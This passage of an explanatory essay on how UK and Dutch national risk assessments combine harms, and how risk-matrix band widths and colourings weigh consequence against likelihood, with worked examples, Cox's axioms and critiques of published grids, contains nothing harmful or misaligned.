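The register now has seven dimensions, but the Cabinet Office's description of its method doesn't give the formula that combines them. The UK government's older method paper for the classified assessment is more detailed. Under that method, departments scored many separate indicators, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment, used an "impact assessment tool" to convert them into an overall score.

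The tool therefore needs a rule both for combining indicators into dimensions and for combining dimensions into the total. Human welfare has nine indicators, including deaths in the UK, casualties, evacuation and temporary shelter, while the economy has only one, cost to the UK. If the tool took a plain mean at both stages, deaths in the UK would have 1.6 per cent of the total weight (a ninth of a seventh) and economic cost would have 14 per cent. Officials would probably notice such a result and correct it, but readers of the register cannot check how.

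The best evidence of how the UK register now combines harms is the government's guide to the 2026 edition, which describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences across seven dimensions". That could mean the worst-harm rule, a sum of amounts, or a mean of the highest few scores. It probably rules out a plain mean of all seven scores, unless officials rescaled the mean afterwards. Under a plain mean, failure of the water supply would need 32 of the 35 possible points to average 4.5 and round up to level 5, including very high scores for security and international relations. But it rose to level 5 because of new analysis of essential services alone, and a change in one dimension can move a mean of seven by less than one point.

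The government's method paper also contains a rule that favours harm spread across categories. A risk that scores 0 in several categories is unlikely to have enough impact to enter the classified assessment, so risk A in the worked example might never reach the matrix. The 2019 edition of the Dutch *National Risk Assessment*, published by RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment, took the opposite approach. It counted a crisis as potentially disruptive if it seriously affected at least one of six national interests.

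Officials face the same problem when they put several secret risks into one published group. In 2015 they chose the position that best represented the spread of risks in each group, taking particular care not to undervalue the most serious ones. In 2023 they used the average, so a group with one risk at level 5 and two at level 2 would appear at level 3, and a reader could not see that it included a catastrophic risk.

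Between the 2019 and 2022 assessments, the government commissioned an outside review, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review*. The government's questions included whether to replace the single worst-case scenario for each risk with several, and how to model the secondary impacts of cascading risks. Both affect the combined score, because a power failure scores on one or two dimensions if the scenario covers only the loss of power, but on most of them if it also includes the loss of water supplies and hospital closures. The review's recommendations included using a range of scenarios and focusing on impact. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023), the findings contributed to changes in that year's register.

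### The Dutch national risk assessment

The Netherlands has published far more about its rule. Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues (2012), in *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, set out the method for officials and experts. Experts write a scenario for each threat and score it on ten criteria, which belong to five national interests:

| National interest | Criteria | Share of weight, equal by criterion | Share of weight, equal by interest |
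|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | Loss of territory; damage to international position | 20% | 20% |
| Physical security | Deaths; serious injury and chronic illness; lack of basic necessities | 30% | 20% |
| Economic security | Costs and damage to the economy | 10% | 20% |
| Ecological security | Long-term damage to nature and the environment | 10% | 20% |
| Social and political stability | Disruption of daily life; harm to the democratic system; social unrest | 30% | 20% |

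Each criterion gets a label from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), or X if it does not apply. The analysts then convert A to E into 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, so each label is worth three times the one below. They add up the numbers for all ten criteria with equal weights. One catastrophic harm therefore counts as much as three very serious ones or nine serious ones.

The factor of three is a value judgement, so the Dutch analysts test it by repeating the calculation with a linear scale, where A to E are worth 1 to 5, and with a factor of ten. Three invented scenarios show how much the choice of scale can matter. The first has one E, the second two Ds and the third four Ds, with X for everything else.

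| Scale | One E | Two Ds | Four Ds | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 8 | 16 | Four Ds, two Ds, one E |
| Factor of 3 | 81 | 54 | 108 | Four Ds, one E, two Ds |
| Factor of 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | One E, four Ds, two Ds |

As the guide explains, the factor of ten draws attention to catastrophic scores and the linear scale to harm spread over many criteria.

A scenario in the 2014 edition, RIVM's *Nationale Risicobeoordeling 6*, shows the same effect. In the scenario, a criminal company launders money through Dutch businesses until it collapses and three ministers resign. Leaving aside democracy and social unrest, experts gave it D for the economy, B for illness and for daily life, A for deaths and for international position, and X for the rest. The economic score supplies 27 of the 35 points, or 77 per cent. Its share would be 40 per cent on a linear scale and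 98 per cent with a factor of ten.

When all criteria have equal weights, an interest's total weight depends on how many criteria the designers divided it into. Suppose an oil spill scores E for nature and X for everything else, while a winter gas failure scores D on all three criteria of physical security. With equal weights for criteria, the two tie at 8.1 points. With equal weights for the five interests, the spill scores 16.2 and the gas failure 5.4. The standard method therefore gives physical security three times the weight of nature, even if nobody decided that it should. For this reason, the Dutch analysts include equal weights for interests among their regular tests.

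They also use four other sets of weights, called preference profiles, which were originally meant to reflect the diversity of values in Dutch society. Willis, Potoglou and colleagues (2012), in *The validity of the preference profiles used for evaluating impacts*, studied whether these profiles were valid and how to develop weights that represent the population. The Dutch guide says research could not confirm that the profiles were valid, so a ranking that holds under all four may not hold across the range of opinions in the population.

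### How far the Dutch rankings moved

Diederik Wijnmalen, one of the method's developers, reported on the first two rounds in the Magazine nationale veiligheid en crisisbeheersing (2009). The analysts, who had 33 scenarios by then, varied the weights, the methods for turning labels into numbers and adding them up, and the experts' upper and lower estimates. They found that the scenarios' positions in the risk diagram were fairly robust. Wijnmalen wrote on behalf of the working group that ran the assessment and did not say how many scenarios changed places.

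The finding is plausible for two reasons. First, if one scenario is at least as bad as another on every criterion and worse on some, no set of weights can reverse their order, and the most severe national disasters tend to score highly on many criteria. Second, the diagram is logarithmic. Doubling a criterion's weight can at most double a scenario's total, which moves the scenario by less than two thirds of a class when each class is three times the one below.

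But small movements in the diagram can change the order of scenarios that are close together. The oil spill and the gas failure start level but end up exactly one class apart when the weights change. Whether that matters depends on how officials use the diagram. Wijnmalen admitted that officials had hardly used the results of these tests when deciding which capabilities to strengthen, perhaps because the analysis was so complicated, and the group planned to simplify it. The diagram had also focused attention less than the group had hoped, possibly because there were still few enough scenarios to study all of them.

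In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, Vlek (2013) made a more fundamental critique. Vlek praised the Dutch method's thoroughness but called its multicriteria evaluation rigid, objected to the forced comparison of very different scenarios, and noted that stakeholders had no part in it. Vlek also warned that expert-run assessments may pre-empt political decisions, and recommended that outsiders review and validate the main components.

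The robustness of the rankings suggests that using equal weights made little difference for the scenarios tested, but it does not show that a flood and the manipulation of public administration belong on one scale, or that experts should be the ones to put them there.

The Dutch designers accept a version of the objection when they refuse to multiply impact by likelihood. They say a single number distracts from the two dimensions behind it, and that people do not always weigh those dimensions equally. Both reasons also apply to the ten criteria, which the designers do merge into one number. They defend this by saying that the diagram is only one input, and that ministers may also consider political motives, uncertainty and how easily a risk can be reduced.

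### Double counting

Double counting happens when the same harm enters the total more than once, and it especially affects sums and means. Suppose designers add two slightly different measures of the one dimension on which risk A scores. A now scores 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2.14, and overtakes B, which still has a mean of 2. The worst-harm rule avoids this problem because repeating a score cannot raise the maximum.

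Double counting often happens when harms are given a money value. Suppose an accident kills 300 people and destroys £400 million of property. On the register's scales, it is at level 4 for deaths and level 3 for cost. If an economist values the deaths at £2.3 million each and adds them to the cost, the total rises to £1.09 billion and reaches level 4, so the same deaths raise both scores. The Dutch method carries a similar risk, because the costs under economic security can include damage to health, and injury and illness also have their own criterion.

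Harms that share a cause can be counted separately without double counting. In the Dutch money-laundering scenario, people lose their jobs when the company collapses. The experts counted the lost business under the economy and the effect on the newly unemployed under daily life, and they debated whether illness caused by the stress of losing a job belonged under physical security. A useful test is whether removing one harm while leaving the others would make things better. Curing the illness would help even if the income were still lost, so the illness is a separate harm. Lost wages and the same workers' lost spending would usually fail this test, so counting both would usually be double counting.

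The Dutch designers use the worst-harm rule within economic security because its harms overlap. Experts score the costs and the damage to the economy's vitality separately, and only the higher score counts. In the money-laundering scenario, costs scored D and vitality scored B. The rule prevents double counting, but it leaves out some harm if the two harms are partly distinct.

Assessors must also decide how far to follow a chain of consequences. Dutch experts count direct effects and those that follow automatically, but not the effects of a decision taken in response, unless that decision is part of the scenario. If the authorities choose to evacuate a town after a chemical accident, the experts normally leave the harm from the evacuation out of the score. The British method has indicators for evacuation and shelter, so British assessors could give the same accident a higher human welfare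 score than Dutch ones, even if both agreed on what would happen.

### What a single score hides about who is harmed

A combined score adds up harms within each dimension and then across dimensions, so it doesn't show which people suffer which harms. Suppose one disaster injures 1,000 people, destroys the homes of another 1,000 and puts another 1,000 out of work. A second disaster does all three things to the same 1,000 people. Both disasters get the same score on every dimension, so any combination of those scores is the same too. Many people would think the second disaster worse, because someone who has lost a home can recover more easily if they still have a job and good health. Others might think the first worse, because it affects three times as many people. None of the four rules can represent either view.

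Scoring harm in money also creates a bias, because the same flood gets a higher economic score in a rich district, where houses are worth more, than in a poor one. Yet a smaller loss can do more damage to a family with no savings. The UK government notes in its guide to the 2026 register that age, mobility, poverty and renting all affect whether people can leave or protect their homes in a flood.

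British departments collect information on such differences. The Cabinet Office asks them how each scenario would affect vulnerable groups, and it set up an expert group to examine the answers for the 2022 assessment, which was the basis for the 2023 register. The data are qualitative and are not part of the seven scored dimensions, so they do not move a risk up the matrix, but planners can use them to decide where to put shelters.

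Rules about whom to count can also exclude people from the score before any harms are combined. The Dutch experts counted only Dutch deaths, so they left out several foreigners among the nine people killed by criminal vendettas in the money-laundering scenario. This did not change the label, because A, the lowest, covers anything below ten deaths, but a scenario with 15 deaths, eight of them foreign, would fall from B to A. The Dutch guide also lets experts lower a score when the affected area is thinly populated. That is reasonable if the score measures total harm, but a village that loses everything may then count for less than a city district that loses a little.

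## How the cells set the weight of consequence against likelihood

A risk's consequence and likelihood levels place it in a cell, which sets its priority level. When one risk would do more harm and another is more likely, their cells' priority levels imply how much extra likelihood a given amount of extra harm is worth. Designers rarely write that figure down, but anyone who knows what the levels stand for can calculate it.

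### The ranking rule

The ranking rule p × c^a multiplies probability p by harm c raised to the power a, the consequence weight. A tenfold increase in harm offsets a fall in likelihood by a factor of 10^a, which is a hundredfold fall when a = 2. When a = 1, the rule ranks risks by expected loss, and when a = 0, the size of the harm makes no difference.

Suppose risk A has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 1 person, and risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 500 people. Risk A has 0.1 expected deaths a year and risk B has 0.05.

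| Consequence weight a | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.008 | A |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | A |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.17 | B |
| 2 | 0.1 | 25 | B |

The two risks tie when 500^a = 1,000, so a = ln 1,000 / ln 500, or about 1.11. At that weight, 500 deaths in one accident count as much as 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. People who agree on every figure can therefore rank A and B differently if one of them gives each death in the large accident slightly more than twice the weight of a death in a separate accident.

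The unit of harm does not affect the ranking, because changing it scales every risk's result by the same factor. Counting deaths in tens, for example, divides every result by 10^a. The rule assumes that a is the same at every scale, so going from 1 death to 10 matters as much, relative to likelihood, as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Someone who wants to give extra weight only to very large disasters needs a more complicated rule.

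### Equal-risk lines

An equal-risk line joins the combinations of consequence and likelihood that rank as equal. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

log p = constant − a × log c

On logarithmic axes, with consequence across and likelihood up, this is a straight line along which likelihood falls by a factor of 10^a for each tenfold increase in harm. A steeper line gives more weight to consequence. The line through risks A and B falls three factors of ten in likelihood over 2.7 factors of ten in harm, which again gives a slope of 1.11. For any two risks, the weight at which they tie is the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their harms.

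The equal-risk lines for expected loss are straight on logarithmic axes but curved on ordinary ones. On an ordinary likelihood axis, a band from 0 to 20 per cent would contain both a 1 in 6 chance and a 1 in 6 million chance. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes partly because they better separate hazards that vary widely in size.

A grid replaces the smooth lines of constant risk with steps. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that if neighbouring bands on both axes differ by a factor of ten, lines of constant risk run diagonally and the expected loss varies a hundredfold within a cell. Cells on neighbouring diagonals therefore cover overlapping ranges of expected loss, so a grid can misrank risks even when its diagonals have the right slope. Cox's formal conditions for colouring a matrix are meant to limit such errors.

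### The width of a category as a weight

Many matrices rank risks by adding the consequence level to the likelihood level or by giving cells on the same diagonal the same colour. One step up in consequence then cancels one step down in likelihood. The width of the steps determines how much extra harm offsets a given drop in likelihood.

Suppose each likelihood level is five times the one below and each consequence level is ten times the one below. A risk that moves up one consequence level and down one likelihood level keeps its score, although it is ten times as bad and a fifth as likely. The implied weight on consequence is a = ln 5 / ln 10, or about 0.70. The matrix therefore gives consequence less weight than expected loss would, even though the axes look equal.

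The difference in expected deaths between cells with the same score grows as the cells get further apart. A 1 in 16 chance of 1 death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths are four steps apart on each axis, in opposite directions, so they get the same score. The first has 0.06 expected deaths and the second has 1.

More generally, let each likelihood level be r times the one below and each consequence level s times the one below, and suppose that the grid trades one consequence level for k likelihood levels. Then

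a = k × ln r / ln s

Designers can use the formula in reverse to choose a weight. If each likelihood level spans a factor of 10 and the scores are added, consequence levels that each span a factor of 10 give a = 1, a factor of 6.8 gives a = 1.2, and a factor of 3.2 gives a = 2. Narrower consequence levels give more weight to consequence because the same increase in consequence moves a risk up more levels.

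The grid in the UK's National Risk Register can give deaths and money different weights. Its likelihood levels, which run from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, rise roughly fivefold at each step. Its bands for deaths also rise roughly fivefold, but its bands for money rise tenfold. A reader who treats cells on the same diagonal as equal therefore uses a = 1 for deaths and about 0.7 for money. For example, a 10 per cent chance of 20 deaths and a 0.08 per cent chance of 2,500 deaths are on the same diagonal, and both have 2 expected deaths. A 10 per cent chance of losing £30 million and a 0.08 per cent chance of losing £30 billion also share a diagonal, but their expected losses are £3 million and £24 million.

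The weight can also change within one column of numbers. In MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard whose grid appeared earlier, a catastrophic accident costs at least $10 million, a critical one at least $1 million and a marginal one at least $100,000. With the probability bands listed earlier, an accident reaches at least "serious" priority at these points:

| Consequence level | Smallest loss | Lowest probability rated "serious" |
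|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10 million | 1 in a million |
| Critical | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Marginal | $100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Moving from marginal to critical multiplies the loss by 10 and divides the probability by 10, so a = 1. Moving from critical to catastrophic also multiplies the loss by 10, but it divides the probability by 1,000, so a = 3. The boundary for "high" priority implies a = 1 between the same two levels. The weight of 3 comes from the committee's very wide "remote" band, and it seems to be an accident of design rather than a sign of strong aversion to catastrophes.

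Bands can also remove likelihood from the ranking of risks that fall in the same band. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Risk Analysis Methodology* (2023) uses four probability levels and makes the two outer ones narrower, to reserve them for events that are more certain to happen or not to happen. It has no level for very low or negligible probabilities, on the grounds that reducing a very unlikely risk to zero may cost far too much. A 1 in 50 chance and a 1 in 50,000 chance would therefore share the lowest level, and only consequence could separate them. The manual also suggests plotting each risk on a graph with contours between low, moderate, significant and high risk. These contours are lines of equal risk, so readers can at least see from their slope how consequence is weighed against likelihood.

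### Why multiplying scores favours the middle

Many organisations multiply the likelihood and consequence level numbers instead of adding them. When each level is ten times the one below, this can give different scores to risks with the same expected loss.

| Consequence level | Likelihood level | Deaths | Probability | Expected deaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
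| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 5 |

The risk in the middle scores almost twice as high as the risks at the ends. A risk can even rank below one with a tenth of its expected deaths. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 deaths scores 2 × 3 = 6, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths scores 5.

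When a matrix multiplies the two scores, raising the consequence level by one adds the likelihood score to the product, and raising the likelihood level by one adds the consequence score. If each level on both scales represents a tenfold increase, the implied weight of consequence relative to likelihood at any cell is therefore roughly the likelihood score divided by the consequence score. This weight is 1 in the middle of the grid, about 5 for frequent minor harms and about 0.2 for rare catastrophes. Few organisations would choose to give the size of a harm the least weight where harms are largest.

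Multiplying the likelihood and consequence scores would be correct if the scores were proportional to real amounts, so that level 5 meant five times the harm of level 1. Adding them is correct if each level multiplies the real amount by a fixed factor. Neither works if one axis is proportional and the other rises by a fixed factor. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that a step on either axis then has the same influence on the score, although one step adds a fixed amount of real risk and the other multiplies it.

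A grid may have this fault without showing any numbers. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, a critique from the US Naval Postgraduate School, reproduces an example from the Australian and New Zealand risk management standard that uses only words:

| Consequence | Rare | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Almost certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Medium | Medium | High | Extreme | Extreme |
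| Major | Low | Medium | High | High | Extreme |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Insignificant | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Numbering the levels on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiplying them reproduces every cell's rating, if products up to 4 are "low", 5 to 10 "medium", 12 to 16 "high" and 20 or more "extreme". Although the grid is symmetrical and so seems neutral between the axes, it can give different ratings to accidents with the same expected loss. On scales where each level is ten times the one below, for example, it rates a possible, major accident "high" and an unlikely, catastrophic one "medium".

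Wall objects to this grid for a different reason. He argues that an insignificant consequence should stay insignificant however likely it is, but the grid raises its priority from low to medium when it is almost certain. He would be right if "insignificant" meant no harm at all. But small harms can add up, and according to Standards Malaysia's reprint of the IEC standard, a frequent, low-impact risk can have large cumulative effects.

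### Stated weights in a US Army matrix

Some designers try to set the balance openly by attaching a weight to each axis. Wall examines one such matrix, from a 2009 guide by the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command. It scores likelihood from 1 to 5 and consequence from 1 to 4, with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence.

| | Negligible | Marginal | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
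| Almost certain | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Highly likely | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Likely | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Almost never | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The printed values in all twenty cells fit a weighted sum, 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × consequence. Wall describes the score as a product, (0.4 × likelihood) × (0.6 × consequence), but that would give 4.8 in the top right cell instead of the printed 4.4.

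The difference matters because constant weights don't change the ranking in a product. The two weights multiply to 0.24, which scales every cell equally. To favour consequence in a product, designers would have to use the weights as exponents. In a sum, the weights do change the ranking. In the Army's matrix, an almost certain but negligible event scores 2.6, and a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8. A product would reverse that order, because 5 × 1 is more than 1 × 4.

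In the weighted sum, one consequence level counts as much as 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 likelihood levels. If each level is the same multiple of the one below it on both axes, the consequence weight is 1.5. If each likelihood level is five times the one below it and each consequence level is ten times the one below it, the weight is 1.05, which removes almost all of the apparent emphasis on consequence. The matrix defines its categories only in words, so its weight could be either of these or something else.

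Wall's illustrations show how widely a could vary even with the Army's weights fixed in the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. In one set of categories, the upper four probability levels start at 5, 25, 80 and 95 per cent, and the upper three cost levels start at 10, 15 and 25 units. With the Army's weights, a is about 6 where the step from 5 to 25 per cent meets the step from 10 to 15 units, and about 0.5 where the step from 80 to 95 per cent meets the step from 15 to 25 units.

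### Reading the weight from a printed grid

The IEC's example grid is the best-known asymmetric one. Its 2009 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *MS IEC/ISO 31010:2011* (2011) reprints, has six consequence levels and five likelihood levels, with I as the highest priority:

| Consequence | A (least likely) | B | C | D | E (most likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (worst) | II | I | I | I | I |
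| 5 | II | II | II | I | I |
| 4 | III | III | II | II | I |
| 3 | IV | III | III | III | II |
| 2 | V | IV | IV | III | III |
| 1 (mildest) | V | V | V | IV | IV |

The standard describes the grid as giving extra weight to consequences, and the cells confirm this. The rarest risk with the worst consequence has priority II, while the most likely risk with the mildest consequence has priority IV. The boundary of a priority level shows how large the weight is. At likelihood E, a risk needs consequence level 3 to reach priority II, and at likelihood A it needs level 5. Two consequence levels therefore offset four likelihood levels, so k = 2. The boundaries of priorities III and IV show the same pattern.

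The 2019 edition advises that each level on both scales should generally be an order of magnitude greater than the one before. On such scales, the 2009 grid has a consequence weight of about 2, so making an accident ten times as bad would raise its rank about as much as making it a hundred times as likely. This is far from ranking by expected loss, which weights the two equally. Readers are unlikely to notice the difference from the grid's Roman numerals.

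Koessler and Schuett read the IEC's 2019 grid as favouring likelihood, which contradicts the standard's own description. They compare two cells. In the grid they suggest for AI companies, a "global" catastrophe with the third-highest likelihood could still have the highest priority, while a "major" harm with the highest likelihood has only the second-highest. They say the IEC's 2019 grid does the opposite. In the 2009 grid, the matching cells both have priority I. One pair of cells cannot settle which axis a whole grid favours, because the weight can vary from one part of the grid to another.

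Koessler and Schuett favour consequence because they consider the likelihoods of AI catastrophes highly uncertain, which is partly an argument about evidence. If a likelihood rating is mostly guesswork, even someone who wants to rank by expected loss should give it less influence on the ranking, which has the same effect as raising a. Giving large disasters extra weight when their likelihoods are well known is a value judgement. A grid that favours consequence because likelihoods are uncertain should change as forecasts improve, so its designers need to record which reason they had.

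In a diagonal grid, one severity level always counts the same as one likelihood level, so the weight of consequence against likelihood depends entirely on the widths of the severity and likelihood bands. The Ministry of Defence reproduces such a grid from an older British defence standard, Def Stan 00-56, with six likelihood levels and four severity levels. Numbering the levels and adding them gives the class of all 24 cells: a sum of 8 or more is class A, 7 is B, 5 or 6 is C, and anything lower is D.

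Some grids with no stated formula come close to ranking by expected loss. Wall reproduces one from the California Department of Transportation that ranks its twelve cells from 1 to 12, with probability bands of 0–0.4, 0.4–0.7 and 0.7–1, and loss bands of $0–20, $20–40, $40–80 and $80–100. Multiplying the midpoints of the bands gives the same ranking, except that the cells at ranks 7 and 8 are swapped. Putting those two in the printed order requires a, the exponent on loss, to be above 1.46, but the order of ranks 2 and 3 requires it to be below 1.07, so no single value fits the whole grid at the midpoints. Wall found no explanation of how the department had ranked the cells.

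Comparing the same two risks under each design can show how far the designs disagree. Suppose the consequence levels start at 1, 10, 100 deaths and so on, and each likelihood level also covers a tenfold range, with the highest, level 5, starting at 1 in 10. Risk A, a 1 in 10 chance of 1 death, has consequence 1 and likelihood 5. Risk B, a 1 in 10,000 chance of 500 deaths, has consequence 3 and likelihood 2.

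| Design | Risk A | Risk B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | 6 | 5 | A |
| Product of levels | 5 | 6 | B |
| Army weights, 0.4 and 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Tie |
| IEC grid, 2009 | IV | III | B |

The Army's weights imply a = 1.5 on these scales, which should put B clearly first. They produce a tie instead because the consequence scale puts 500 deaths in the same category as 100.

### The decision maker's preferences

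Wall mainly objects that likelihood and consequence cannot determine a ranking by themselves. He traces the two-axis matrix to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick (1981), who defined risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the outcome would be. Wall adds a fourth question, how the decision maker feels about the outcomes. In decision theory, a function v(y) gives each outcome y a value, and people choose between options by comparing their expected values, the sum of p × v(y) over all outcomes. The term c^a in the ranking rule is a simple function of this kind.

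Kaplan and Garrick stopped at three questions because, as Wall notes, they wanted to give the public information to evaluate and leave it to democratic politics to establish preferences.

Wall illustrates the fourth question with a simulation that produces a full probability distribution of total earthquake costs over 20 years. He assumes a decision maker who counts costs above a reference point of 20 units as losses and weights losses five times as heavily as gains. The expected value is −8.4, so this person finds the risk significant. If the reference point were above about 27.8 units, the expected value would be positive and the risk would not be significant, even though the forecast is the same. Better earthquake data could not determine where the reference point should be.

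Matrices still contain preferences, because every colouring implies some weight, as the grids above show. Wall partly accepts this. He treats colours and scores as attempts to supply the missing element, but objects that they are meaningless if the decision maker did not choose them. This is a fair criticism of grids whose weight nobody calculated. A department that adopts the IEC example without checking its band widths could end up with a consequence weight of 2 when its managers would have chosen 1.

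His claim that multiplying scores assumes neutrality towards risk is less secure. It holds when the consequence scores are proportional to real amounts. But on tenfold scales, as shown above, the implied weight ranges from about 0.2 to 5 within one grid, so multiplying does not reflect a consistent attitude to risk.

Wall recommends prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose under risk, as the source of v. In this model the value of a loss grows as a power of its size, and he reports typical estimates of the exponent between 0.5 and 0.8. If the reference point is no harm at all, that exponent is the consequence weight. A matrix built on it would give large disasters less weight than expected loss does. At a = 0.7, risk A would outrank risk B by a factor of about 13. The model also weights losses more heavily than gains, but this would not change the ratio, because it multiplies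 both risks equally. How people choose does not settle how a safety agency should rank disasters, so whether the agency should use a weight above 1 is a further value judgement.

An agency can still find out what its managers prefer. The 2019 IEC standard advises designers to check that the actions a draft matrix suggests match the organisation's attitude to risk. One test is to ask managers how unlikely an accident with 500 deaths would have to be to deserve the same priority as a 1 in 10 chance of one death. An answer of 1 in 5,000 means a = 1, and 1 in 50,000 means a ≈ 1.37. If the draft grid implies a = 2, the designers need to change either the cells or the widths of the bands.

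## Rankings that depend on the design of the matrix

Two people can rank the same risks differently because they give consequence different weights. A ranking can also change because of the matrix's design, for example when the designers move a boundary between levels, even if nobody has changed their mind about the facts or about what matters.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* gives an example with two oil leaks. A car leaks half a litre every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On the consequence scale, the car's leak scores 2 and the plane's scores 4. On the likelihood scale, a weekly event scores 3, a monthly event 2 and a yearly event 1. The plane's leak happens twice a year, which falls between monthly and yearly. A rater who rounds it to "yearly" gives the plane 4 × 1 = 4 and the car 2 × 3 = 6, so the car ranks first. A rater who rounds it to "monthly"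 gives the plane 4 × 2 = 8, so the plane ranks first.

The rule p × c^a can show whether a value judgement could justify a given ranking. The car leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. The car ranks first only if a is below about 0.61, which means one 100-litre spill counts for less than 26 half-litre spills. The rater who wrote "yearly" didn't adopt that view, though someone could hold it.

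### Cox's three axioms

Cox asked in 2008 what a matrix must look like if its colours are to agree with a ranking by expected loss. Likelihood and consequence both start at zero, green marks the lowest priority and red the highest. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, sets out the three axioms:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
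- Betweenness: any line that starts in a green cell and ends in a red one, rising in both likelihood and consequence, passes through a cell of another colour. A slight worsening therefore cannot move a risk from the lowest priority to the highest.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour.

No grid can fully satisfy consistent colouring, because lines of equal expected loss slope downwards while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. Cox therefore applies the requirement only to red and green cells. A cell must be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. It must be green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in a red cell. Cells that fit neither rule get an intermediate colour.

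### Why the lowest row and column cannot be red

Suppose that the bottom left cell is green and a designer colours some other cell in the lowest likelihood row red.

1. Take a risk in the middle of the green cell. Its likelihood and consequence are both above zero, so its expected loss is some amount r above zero.
2. The red cell extends down to a likelihood of zero. Take a risk in that cell and lower its likelihood while keeping its consequence the same. Its expected loss shrinks towards zero, so it falls below r while the risk is still in the red cell.
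3. The red cell now contains a smaller risk than the green cell does, which weak consistency forbids.

The cell therefore cannot be red. The same argument with the axes swapped shows that no cell in the lowest consequence column can be red either. For example, suppose each axis has four equal bands and the largest possible loss is £100 million. A 1 per cent chance of losing £90 million is in the lowest row and has an expected loss of £0.9 million. A 20 per cent chance of losing £20 million is in the green corner and has an expected loss of £4 million.

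A red cell can't share an edge with a green one either. Suppose a green cell covers losses of £25–50 million and the red cell next to it covers £50–75 million, both at likelihoods of 50 to 75 per cent. A 74 per cent chance of losing £49 million is then green, although its expected loss of £36 million is higher than the £26 million expected from a 51 per cent chance of losing £51 million, which is red. A matrix that satisfies weak consistency therefore needs at least three colours.

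Together, the axioms leave designers little freedom. With equal bands and three colours, a 3×3 matrix has only one permitted colouring, and so does a 4×4 matrix. A 5×5 matrix has two. This is the 4×4 colouring:

| Likelihood | £0–25m | £25–50m | £50–75m | £75–100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 50–75% | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 25–50% | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
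| 0–25% | Green | Green | Green | Green |

Even this grid misranks some risks. A 24 per cent chance of losing £99 million is rated green and has an expected loss of about £24 million, while a 26 per cent chance of losing £26 million is rated yellow and has an expected loss of about £7 million. The axioms guarantee only that red risks are larger than green ones.

### Random pairs and negative correlation

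Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two risks of the same colour are tied, and yellow risks overlap in size with the others, so colours guarantee an order only when one risk is red and the other green. The share of such pairs depends on where the risks fall. If risks were spread evenly over the 4×4 grid above, 22 per cent of pairs would be red and green. In a register of 100 risks with 5 red and 60 green, only 300 of the 4,950 pairs would be, or 6 per cent.

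Cox's most serious finding concerns risks whose likelihood and consequence are negatively correlated, so that the worse ones tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that this pattern is common because safety work concentrates on making severe accidents rare. In Cox's example, each risk's likelihood equals the same constant minus its consequence. The matrix has two levels on each axis. Risks that are low on both axes have low priority, those high on both have high priority, and the rest have medium priority.

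Suppose that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, and that both axes run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 has low priority and an expected loss of 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.05 has medium priority but an expected loss of only 0.035. Under this constraint, every medium risk has an expected loss below 0.125 and every low risk has one of at least 0.125. The matrix therefore gets every comparison between the two groups wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

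### Which results depend on expected loss

All of these findings use expected loss (a = 1) as the true ranking. That choice is a value judgement, so some of the errors Cox identified may be disagreements about values.

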